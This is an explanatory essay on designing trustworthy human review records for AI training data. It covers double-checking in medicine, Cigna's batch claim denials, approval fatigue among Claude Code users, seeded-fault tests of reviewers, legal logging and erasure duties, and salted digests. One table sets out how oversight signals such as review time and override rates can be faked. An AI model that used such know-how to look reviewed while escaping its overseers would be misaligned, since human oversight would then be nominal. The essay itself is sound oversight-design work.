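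In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records to find errors. The study distinguishes independent checks from primed ones, in which one nurse tells the other something that may influence the check, such as the dose before the second nurse has worked it out.

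| | Double-check compulsory | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a full double-check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Odds of an error, relative to doses without one | 0.89 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Where the hospital required a double check, the data were consistent with anything from about a third lower odds of an error to a fifth higher, including no difference. Almost all of these checks were primed. Only 36 of the 3,563 doses (1%) had an independent check, so the study provides very little evidence on whether independent checks work. Where nurses could choose which doses to double-check, the checked doses had fewer errors, but nurses may have been more careful with those doses even without the check.

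The wider evidence is no stronger. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. Of those three, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule.

The study that found no significant difference was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, and its data are more encouraging than that result suggests. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. With a double-check, 33% noticed the wrong dose and all noticed the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% with a single check. The numbers are small, and the two groups handled different drugs, so the double-check group may have been more careful because it was handling insulin. In this study, nurses found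 both errors more often when they checked independently than when one primed the other.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older trial that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without, a difference of one error in about 1,160 doses. Westbrook and colleagues timed a double-check at 6.4 minutes on average. If the checks in the older trial took as long, avoiding each error would have taken about 124 hours of checking. This figure is rough because the trial relied partly on staff to report errors and must have missed many.

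People can also miss an error in the step they are checking. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still be corrected when the nurses double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and not recognised the mistake.

### Judging before looking

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, helps explain why so few people check independently. It found that primed checks had developed because the hospitals required two signatures and the nurses lacked the time and staff for two real checks. Some nurses also thought a fresh check was pointless when the same patient had received the same dose for three shifts. The study calls the process "performative at best". A log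 of these checks would have contained two correct names for every dose, even though the checks were not independent.

An example with invented numbers shows how priming can weaken a second review. Suppose Ben and Chi each miss 20% of faulty answers. If they judge independently and do not tend to overlook the same faults, they will both miss only $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4%, of the faulty answers. If Chi sees Ben's "pass" first and therefore overlooks 80% of the faulty answers he missed, they will both miss $0.2 \times 0.8$, or 16%, although the laboratory still pays for two reviewers.

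Keeping reviewers apart does not make them fully independent. If the review tool had shown Chi the same shortened preview of answer 17 that it showed Ben, Chi would also have concluded that the dose was missing, even without talking to Ben.

Chi's ruling was a primed check, since Chi had read Ben's entry first. An adjudicator has to read that entry to understand the dispute, but Chi could first judge answer 17 without seeing Ben's verdict and save that judgment as an entry. Chi would then read Ben's reason and make the ruling. Anyone reading the log could see whether Ben's entry had changed Chi's mind.

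The same applies when the first judgment comes from a machine, so *DOCUEVAL* withholds the AI's assessment until reviewers have finished their own. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences and adds a justification for each criterion, with excerpts from the document. Reviewers can mark the AI's reasoning as wrong and explain why. The design is sound in principle, but nobody has shown that it works better than showing the AI's assessment first. The only evaluation is a demonstration in which the developers simulated the peer review of one research paper, and it did not measure how many errors reviewers caught with either order.

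Medicine is also an imperfect guide to rubrics. When a nurse compares a dose with a prescription, there is usually a right answer. Ben and Chi often have to interpret a criterion, which leaves more room for honest disagreement and perhaps for a colleague's influence, though no study cited here measured this.

### Collusion, delay and shared responsibility

Separation of duties fails if the separated people collude. Wang and Li observe that two close relatives are much more likely to collude than two strangers, and propose that software should store such relationships and keep those people apart. A laboratory should probably treat managers and their staff the same way, because Ben may not dare to fail an answer that his manager wants. Keeping these people apart isn't enough if Ben and Chi both earn a bonus for every answer that enters the training data, because each will lean towards "pass"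 even without colluding.

Delay is a more common objection. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 publications, found that nurses skipped checks when they were busy, interrupted or had no second nurse available. It recommends requiring double checks only in riskier situations. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, accepts that good studies are lacking but also favours judicious use. For the laboratory, a second independent review of every answer would take about 1,000 hours a month. Reviewing only the tenth of answers that recommend a drug with a narrow safe dose would take 100 hours, which might give reviewers time to do it properly.

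A second reviewer can make the first less careful. Ben may read quickly because he expects Chi to catch anything serious, while Chi trusts that Ben has read closely. Zhao and colleagues describe this risk among nurses, along with junior staff's reluctance to question a senior colleague's work. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must explicitly assign oversight tasks to particular people. In the laboratory, Ben could be responsible for scoring each criterion and Chi for checking whether the evidence supports the score, with a separate log field for each task. Anyone investigating a missed fault could then ask each of them about their own task.

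## Does the record show that the reviewer examined the case?

Assigning separate tasks to Ben and Chi achieves little if either approves answers without reading them. Suppose Eva gives final approval to answers that have passed review and adjudication, and 3% of them still contain a fault. If she approves them all unread, she will be right 97% of the time. Each of her entries will have her signature and the correct rubric version, no entry will be missing, and every hash will match.

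Eva's review would be nominal, meaning that she would record a decision on a case without examining it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. Eva does have that power, but anyone who read her entries would be under a similar illusion, because they would think she had examined the case.

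### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The times in a record are sometimes enough to show that a review was nominal. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied claims. In many states, a doctor at the insurer must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". An algorithm checked each test or treatment against a list of the ones Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis and flagged any mismatch. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

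Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes a claim. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Cigna had these figures because it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared such cases.

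Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. A former official who helped conceive the system said Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

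The times make it very hard to believe that a doctor had considered each patient, as the signed letters implied. The denials could still have been right, since the algorithm may have applied Cigna's list correctly. In one of the letters, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test as "not medically necessary". The patient, himself a doctor, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

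One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. With so few appeals, a company could overturn very few of its denials even if many of them were bad.

### When there is too much to review

People who approve the actions of AI agents also face many small decisions. Claude Code, a program in which an AI agent writes and runs code, can ask the user for permission before each command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic uses "approval fatigue" to mean clicking "approve" so often that people stop paying close attention.

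The 97% alone does not prove fatigue, because most of the commands are probably harmless. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, so they evidently don't approve everything. (A plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.)

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. One such click can cover hundreds of later commands. A log of those commands should show that a standing rule allowed them. Otherwise, readers will think someone considered each one.

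Reviewers of finished code have a similar problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company reached the goal after ten months, but review changed along the way:

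| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

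In absolute numbers, people commented on more pull requests by the end. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number without one rose from 61 to about 245.

A silent approval can follow a careful reading, since a reviewer may have nothing to add to a good change. He and colleagues also looked for signs of worse code and found none. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers did not approve AI-written code more easily either, since it received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month.

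He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their measures would miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones a thinner review is most likely to let through. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending on it.

The evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted formal reviews in 2,135 code repositories from organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people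 and AI had no explicit review before someone closed them, although a maintainer can read a change closely and accept it without filling in a review.

### Four signals and how to fake them

The laboratory could search its own log for signs that Eva examined her cases:

| Signal | Worrying reading | Innocent explanation | How to satisfy it without reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Four seconds on an answer | The answer is one sentence long | Open the answer, make coffee, approve |
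| Documents opened | Eva never opened the drug guideline | She knows the page by heart or has it on paper | Open every document and close it again |
| Override rate | No rejections in 100 answers | All 100 were good | Reject a few at random |
| Disagreement between reviewers | Eva and Chi never differ | The cases were clear | Both approve everything |

A careful reviewer can have an override rate of zero by chance. If 3% of answers are faulty, even a perfect reviewer has about a 5% chance of seeing no faulty answers among 100, because $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.048. If 20 perfect reviewers each check 100 answers, the laboratory should expect about one of them to override nothing and look suspicious.

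An override rate is also easy to fake. Suppose Eva receives 1,000 answers, 30 of them faulty, and rejects 30 at random without reading any. On average, she will reject 29 good answers and one faulty one. Her override rate is 3%, the same as a perfect reviewer's, but she is right only about 94% of the time. If she had approved everything, she would have been right 97% of the time, but her override rate of 0% would have looked worse in the log.

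Disagreement between reviewers is similarly weak evidence that they examined the cases. If Eva and Chi both approve everything, they agree on 100% of cases. Cohen's kappa does not help, because the agreement expected by chance is also 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A careful reviewer who joined them would disagree with both and might look like the problem.

An extreme figure in the log can still be very informative. Nobody reads 50 patient files in ten seconds, and if the log shows that Eva never opened an answer, she needs a good explanation for approving it. A normal figure is much weaker evidence that she did her job, and it becomes weaker once she knows that someone is monitoring it.

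### How accurate are activity logs?

Hospitals have the most experience with such signals. In the United States, electronic health record systems must log who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did in it. Researchers use these logs to study how doctors and nurses work. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, for example, used them to identify which earlier notes clinicians had opened around a patient's visit.

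The logs accurately record when something happened on the computer. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compares log times with those noted by observers at 101 clinic visits. The average difference was well under a minute for events such as the physician logging in or out.

Audit logs can be inaccurate measures of how long somebody worked. Rule, Chiang and Hribar reviewed 85 studies in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* and found only nine that had checked their measures by direct observation. Compared with observation, logs overestimated the time spent in the record per patient by 43% in one study and underestimated it by 33% in another. In a study that checked the type of activity, researchers had initially misclassified 5.9% of logged actions.

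Much of the error comes from gaps in the log. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022) point out in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* that when the log shows nothing for three minutes, the doctor may have been reading a note or may have left the room. Software makers deal with this by setting a cut-off. Epic, a large supplier, stops counting a user as active when more than five seconds pass between clicks or keystrokes. Under that rule, Eva could read an answer attentively for six minutes without touching the mouse and have almost none of that time counted, while someone who scrolled up and down at random for six minutes would have all of it counted.

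*Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the cut-off matters by comparing logs with screen recordings for 91 working days of individual staff in a children's intensive care unit. The total time logged in matched the recordings closely, and each logged minute corresponded to about 45 seconds of active use. But active time calculated from the log with a one-minute cut-off had a median of 10 minutes a day, compared with 47 minutes in the recordings. The recordings themselves could not show whether anyone was looking at the screen.

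If the laboratory uses a cut-off to measure "active review time", it should watch a few reviewers at work and compare the logged time with the time they spend reviewing. An untested cut-off could make its most thoughtful readers look idle.

### Seeded items

The laboratory can test directly whether reviewers notice faults. A seeded item is a case with a known fault, placed among real cases. If Eva notices a share $d$ of all faults, and the faults are about equally hard to notice, the chance that she misses $k$ seeded items in a row is

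$$(1-d)^k$$

A reviewer who notices half of all faults has about a 3% chance of missing five in a row ($0.5^5 \approx 0.031$). A reviewer who approves everything will miss all five, so five misses are 32 times as likely from that reviewer as from the first.

The laboratory could instead have somebody reread a sample of the answers Eva approved, but this is much less efficient. 100 of her approvals will contain about three faulty answers if she approves everything, and one or two if she catches half of the faults. Chance could easily hide such a small difference.

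Anthropic's test of permission requests was in effect a large seeded-item study. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. This changed only the displayed text, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share who blocked it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

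An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that people missed, but it missed six that people caught. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working in somebody else's test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. People may be more careful with their own work, but the decline over a session is still a concern for anyone who asks reviewers to make hundreds of decisions a day.

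A reviewer who noticed faults as rarely as those testers did would miss the faults in five seeded items in a row about 48% of the time, perhaps while trying to do the job properly. Five misses show that Eva's reviews offer little protection, but not whether she is lazy, tired or badly trained.

False accusations are another risk. If the laboratory tests 50 reviewers who each notice half of all faults, it should expect one or two of them to miss all five seeds by chance. It should give those reviewers more seeds before drawing any conclusion. To estimate one person's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, it would need about 100 seeds, or ten hours of reading at six minutes each.

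Somebody also has to write believable faults. A reviewer who learns that seeded answers always contain a tenfold overdose can search for large numbers and ignore the rest. Seeds can only contain faults that somebody has thought of, so a good result is only weak evidence that a reviewer would catch unfamiliar ones. Seeds also change what reviewers expect. If the laboratory adds five seeds to 100 answers, three of them faulty, the share of faulty answers rises from 3% to almost 8%, and Eva may read more carefully than she would without the seeds.

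An append-only log must eventually show which cases were seeded, or an inquiry might mistake them for real answers, but Eva must not be able to look them up in advance. The person who plants them can enter a digest of the list before the month begins, computed with a random number so that nobody can guess the list, and add the list afterwards. The data pipeline needs the list from the start, or the laboratory will train its model on any planted overdose that Eva misses.

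### What a stated reason proves

Ben's reason for failing answer 17, "No maximum daily dose", is more useful than a time or a click because someone else can check it. Chi compared it with the full file and found that they did not match, because Ben had seen only the preview. If Ben had written "does not meet the criteria", the mismatch would have been much harder to see.

A specific reason is good evidence that whoever wrote it knew something about the case. But Ben may not have written it, since a language model can produce a plausible sentence about an answer in seconds. Even if he wrote it honestly, the reason he gave may not be what led to his decision.

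*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) showed that people can give reasons for a choice they did not make. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in some rounds used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these switches. The rest of the time they explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected, and some praised features that only that face had. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

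Participants probably had only a weak preference between two strangers' faces, and they had no written criteria. Someone who has just applied criterion 4 to a painkiller probably understands her reasons better. But the experiment points to a serious risk in asking for reasons later. If a software fault had recorded a "pass" that Eva never gave, and the inquiry asked her about it in June, she might sincerely and convincingly explain why she gave it.

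The laboratory can make the reason field more useful by asking for something checkable, such as the sentence in the answer that meets or breaks each criterion. It should ask for this on passes as well as failures, because if only a "fail" requires an explanation, reviewers can finish faster by choosing "pass".

Having to give reasons can also improve the decision, depending on the circumstances. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of psychological research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in accuracy and in how people reached the decision rather than in the result.

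People tend to move towards an audience's view when they know what it is, and they tend to defend their decision if they learn of the audience only afterwards. Eva should therefore know before she starts that somebody may question her about any answer, because a first request for reasons at the inquiry in June cannot improve a judgment made in March. The person who questions her should not be a manager who is known to want more training data.

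### How people behave when a record is permanent

An append-only log keeps a reviewer's mistakes and doubts as well as the final verdict, and reviewers who know this may behave differently. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) studies a comparable change in the committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Staff had long taped the committee's meetings to help write the minutes, but members generally did not know that transcripts were kept. They found out in 1993, and the Federal Reserve then agreed to publish the transcripts with a delay of about five years.

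Hansen and colleagues used software to compare what members said before and after the change. They paid particular attention to newer members, who had more of a reputation to build and so more reason to care about the transcripts. When discussing the state of the economy, these members used more figures and covered a wider range of topics after the change, which suggests that they prepared more. When the committee debated interest rates, the newer members took less part and kept closer to the chairman's topics. Hansen and colleagues also measured how much each member influenced what others said later, and concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm of greater conformity.

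A laboratory's reviewers differ from central bankers in ways that could shift the balance in either direction. Ben usually works alone, so he has no chairman to imitate while he reads. But his managers, who decide whether he keeps his job, may see his entry the same afternoon rather than five years later. A junior reviewer who thinks a senior colleague is wrong may agree anyway if the log will keep the disagreement under both their names.

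The log is still worth keeping, because without it the inquiry would have only people's memories. The laboratory can reduce the pressure to conform by saving each reviewer's first judgment before they see anyone else's. It can also offer "uncertain" as a respectable verdict that sends the case to another reviewer, and let people discuss hard cases without a transcript, as long as whoever then decides records the decision and the reasons.

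An organization should also be careful about what it rewards reviewers for. Ranking them monthly by speed, as Cigna's scorecards did, encourages them to approve without reading, and if they are ranked by how often colleagues overturn them, they are encouraged to guess what their colleagues will say.

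## What must be kept by law, and what must be erased?

The law limits the laboratory's choice of how long to keep its records. Some laws require organisations to keep records, data protection law requires them to delete personal data they no longer need, and a court can forbid a planned deletion.

### Logging and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The record-keeping duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes listed in *EU AI Act*: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the organisation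 that uses it monitor its operation.

None of these purposes mentions a reviewer's decision. Article 12 names people only in its special list for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. For those systems, the logs must record at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked its input
- the input that led to a match
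- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item refers to Article 14, on human oversight. That article requires all high-risk systems to let the people overseeing them interpret, disregard or override an output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification it adds that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. (Laws on policing, migration, border control and asylum may waive the second person where they consider the requirement disproportionate.)

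Suppose a stadium camera matches a visitor with someone on a list of banned fans, and two guards confirm the match. The log must identify both guards, but the list in Article 12 does not include what each concluded, why, or whether one had seen the other's decision. If the second guard just went along with the first, the log could look the same as if they had judged separately, just as two signatures in a hospital can hide that the second checker already knew the first one's answer.

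Article 19 applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

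Six months is a short time to keep logs that an inquiry may need. The 1 June inquiry into answer 17 would come in time, but by December the logs from March could have been lawfully deleted. By comparison, the High Court's 2019 Horizon judgment dealt with transactions going back to 2000.

The Act does not require tamper-evident logs, and it sets no general schema for recording human decisions. A provider could keep its logs in an ordinary database that an administrator can edit, without breaking any explicit rule in Article 12. The Act's general duties on security and quality management might still make that a poor choice.

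Also, Article 12 probably would not cover answer 17. Ben and Chi judged it in a separate review tool while the laboratory was preparing training data, so the AI system generated no log of their decisions. If the model later became part of a high-risk medical device, the provider's duties on technical documentation would matter more. The provider would have to describe how it selected the training data and, where relevant, how people labelled it, and keep that documentation for ten years after the device reached the market. Ana's rubric would probably belong in the documentation, but Ben's individual "fail" might not.

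### Dates and unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

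Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into requirements engineers can implement. The two that matter most for logs are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation, and prEN 18229-1, its European counterpart. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act.

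Neither standard was finished by the summer of 2026. National bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. On 28 May the European draft went out for enquiry, the round in which national bodies comment. In July Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed both as under development, along with a European standard and an international guide on human oversight.

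The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first deadline. The European standards bodies may skip the final vote on an AI standard if the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. The first version could therefore be published with faults that the comments had already identified.

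According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from a system's automatic logs, how the system was functioning, in enough detail to show whether it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An inquiry into Chi's ruling needs something other than a reconstruction of the machine's behaviour. Only the clauses on remote biometric identification include a heading for the people involved in review.

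Two details of the draft would still help a designer of review records. First, its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a missed review is also an event, although the draft doesn't give this example. Second, where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months.

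The draft's cover reads "prEN 18229-1", but the header on its inner pages reads "prEN 18226-1". Someone who received a single page might file it under the wrong standard, a kind of confusion that a digest on every version would settle.

### Three older rules that are more exact

American regulators have regulated electronic records for decades, and some of their rules come closer to what the inquiry needs.

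The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule 21 CFR Part 11, in effect since 1997, covers electronic records that other FDA rules require, for example in drug manufacturing and clinical trials. Organisations must use secure, computer-generated audit trails to log and timestamp every entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the record's earlier contents. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship.

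Chi's entry would satisfy the last requirement only if it recorded that Chi signed as adjudicator. Dov's correction would fit the rule because entry 3 stays readable beside entry 7. Part 11 does not require a reason for a change, so Dov could have left out the explanation. In guidance from 2003, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing several parts of the rule, including the one on audit trails, while the underlying record-keeping rules still applied.

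For many years, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required firms that trade securities to use write-once storage for any records they kept electronically. In 2022 the SEC added the option of keeping a complete, timestamped audit trail of every modification and deletion, including who made it where applicable. The trail must allow someone to recreate the original record. Firms must keep most of the covered records for three or six years.

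This alternative suits a review log because it allows corrections as long as the earlier text is kept. It doesn't require a hash chain or an outside witness, so an investigator may still have to trust the firm's system. No storage rule can recover messages that were never saved. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan's securities business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because its employees had discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on personal phones, and the firm had preserved none of those messages.

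The third set of rules, SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies must select measures from it, and many companies use it voluntarily. Control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit logs from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and lists stronger options such as cryptographic protection and storage on a separate system. Control AU-10 requires evidence that a particular person performed an action, so that they can't credibly deny it later. One of its options is to keep a record of who reviewed or released a piece of information. Control AC-5 requires separation of duties.

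AU-10 covers only the actions that the organisation names, and AC-5 covers only the duties that it decides to separate. A laboratory could adopt both, name logins as the only actions that need evidence, and still be unable to show that Chi wrote entry 5.

| Rule | Changes to a record | The person | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | No explicit rule | Named only for remote biometric identification | At least six months |
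| 21 CFR Part 11 | Earlier content must stay visible | Name, time and meaning of the signature | As long as the record itself |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Full audit trail or write-once storage | Identity of whoever changed the record, where applicable | Three or six years for most records |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Protection against unauthorised changes | Evidence for actions the organisation chooses | The organisation decides |

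None of these rules mentions rubrics. The laboratory could combine the FDA's rule on signatures with the SEC's rule on recreating the original record, then add the rubric's version and digest.

### Erasure under data protection law

Suppose the medical question behind answer 17 came from a real patient in the EU and included her birth date and a description of her kidney disease. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, the laboratory may keep the data in a form that identifies her only as long as its purpose requires, and must often erase the data if she asks. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the laboratory has to justify the one it chooses.

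Despite the right to erasure, the laboratory may refuse to erase data if a law requires it to keep them, or if it needs them to bring or defend a legal claim. If the patient wrote on 2 June, the day after the inquiry began, the laboratory would have a reasonable case for delaying erasure. It would have a much weaker case for keeping every patient's question for 20 years because someone might sue.

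Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act therefore does not give log retention priority over a legal duty to erase.

Correction causes less trouble than erasure. The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by a supplementary statement. A correcting entry can often satisfy this right, though the laboratory may have to restrict access to the original entry if it is harmful to the patient.

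Erasing data from an append-only log is hardest when the log is on a public blockchain, because thousands of computers may hold copies. In guidelines issued for consultation in April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised organisations against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles. It did not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and warned that if nobody had planned for erasure, compliance might require deleting the whole blockchain. A laboratory that keeps its log on its own servers can physically delete anything in it, so it has even less of an excuse for failing to erase data.

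### Content outside, digest inside

The usual solution is to keep personal content outside the log and put only a digest of it inside. A plain digest is not enough to protect something like a birth date, because there are so few possible dates that someone with the log could compute the digest of each one and find the match.

If an entry holds $H(\text{birth date})$, anyone with a copy of the log can recover the date by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and seeing which digest matches. An ordinary laptop can compute more than a million such hashes a second, so the search takes less than a tenth of a second. It works even after the laboratory has deleted the date from its files. Hashing a longer text is safer only if the reader can't guess the text. Somebody who knows the patient's whole question except her birth date has only about 36,500 versions to try.

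The laboratory can prevent this by adding a secret random value. For each piece of content $m$, it generates a random value $r$ of, say, 16 bytes and enters in the log

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Someone who wants to test a birth date now has to guess $r$ as well, which has $2^{128}$ possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all for a single date would take about $10^{19}$ years.

The value $r$ has to stay secret, and each item needs its own. If the laboratory stored $r$ in the log beside the digest, an attacker would again need only 36,500 guesses. If it used one value for all patients, it could not delete that value for one patient without losing the ability to check the rest.

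For answer 17 the process would run like this:

1. The review tool encrypts the medical question with a key that it uses for nothing else, and saves the encrypted text outside the log.
2. It stores $r$ in the same place, also encrypted, and enters $c$ in the log.
3. To check the evidence, the inquiry receives the question and $r$, recomputes $c$ and compares it with the log.
4. To erase the question, the laboratory deletes the text, $r$ and the key, and adds an entry that records the date, the legal ground and who approved the deletion.

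The hash chain stays valid throughout, because it covers $c$ and never covered the question itself.

Deleting the key makes every copy of the encrypted text unreadable at once, including copies the laboratory can't reach, such as those on a write-once backup. With one 32-byte key per case and 10,000 cases a month, ten years of keys take up about 38 megabytes.

Deleting a key does not erase readable copies of the question that somebody may have exported, and a key that is also in a backup can be restored. The laboratory could keep key backups for only 30 days, so that a deletion becomes final within that time. Future computers may also break today's encryption, which is a reason to delete the encrypted text wherever possible and treat key deletion as a second safeguard.

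The log heads that the laboratory sends to its witnesses are a smaller worry. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of names is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could reasonably identify the person. A hospital that holds only a 32-byte head, computed from random-valued digests, almost certainly could not identify anyone from it.

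Free text needs the most care. If Ben writes "No maximum daily dose for Mrs Lind", her name is in the log itself. Reasons should stay outside the log as well, with their own digests and random values. If a name still gets into an entry and the log uses a Merkle tree, the laboratory can delete the entry's text but keep its leaf hash, and every other entry remains verifiable. This protects Mrs Lind only if the entry also contained a random value.

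### After the patient's question is gone

By June the record of answer 17 had eight entries. Suppose that the inquiry has ended, the patient asks the laboratory to erase her data, and the laboratory adds entry 9 to record the deletion. How much somebody can still reconstruct depends on how finely the laboratory divided the material. The right-hand column assumes separate keys and random values for the question, the answer and each reason, and an answer that reveals nothing about her:

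| What somebody may ask later | If everything had one key | If the question had its own key |
|---|---|---|
| Who ruled, when, and under which rubric? | Still in the log | Still in the log |
| Which criteria did Ben mark as not met? | Still in the log | Still in the log |
| Did the answer state the maximum dose? | Lost | The answer survives |
| Was the painkiller suitable for this patient? | Lost | Lost |
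| Is a copy found elsewhere the question Ben saw? | Nobody can confirm it | Nobody can confirm it |

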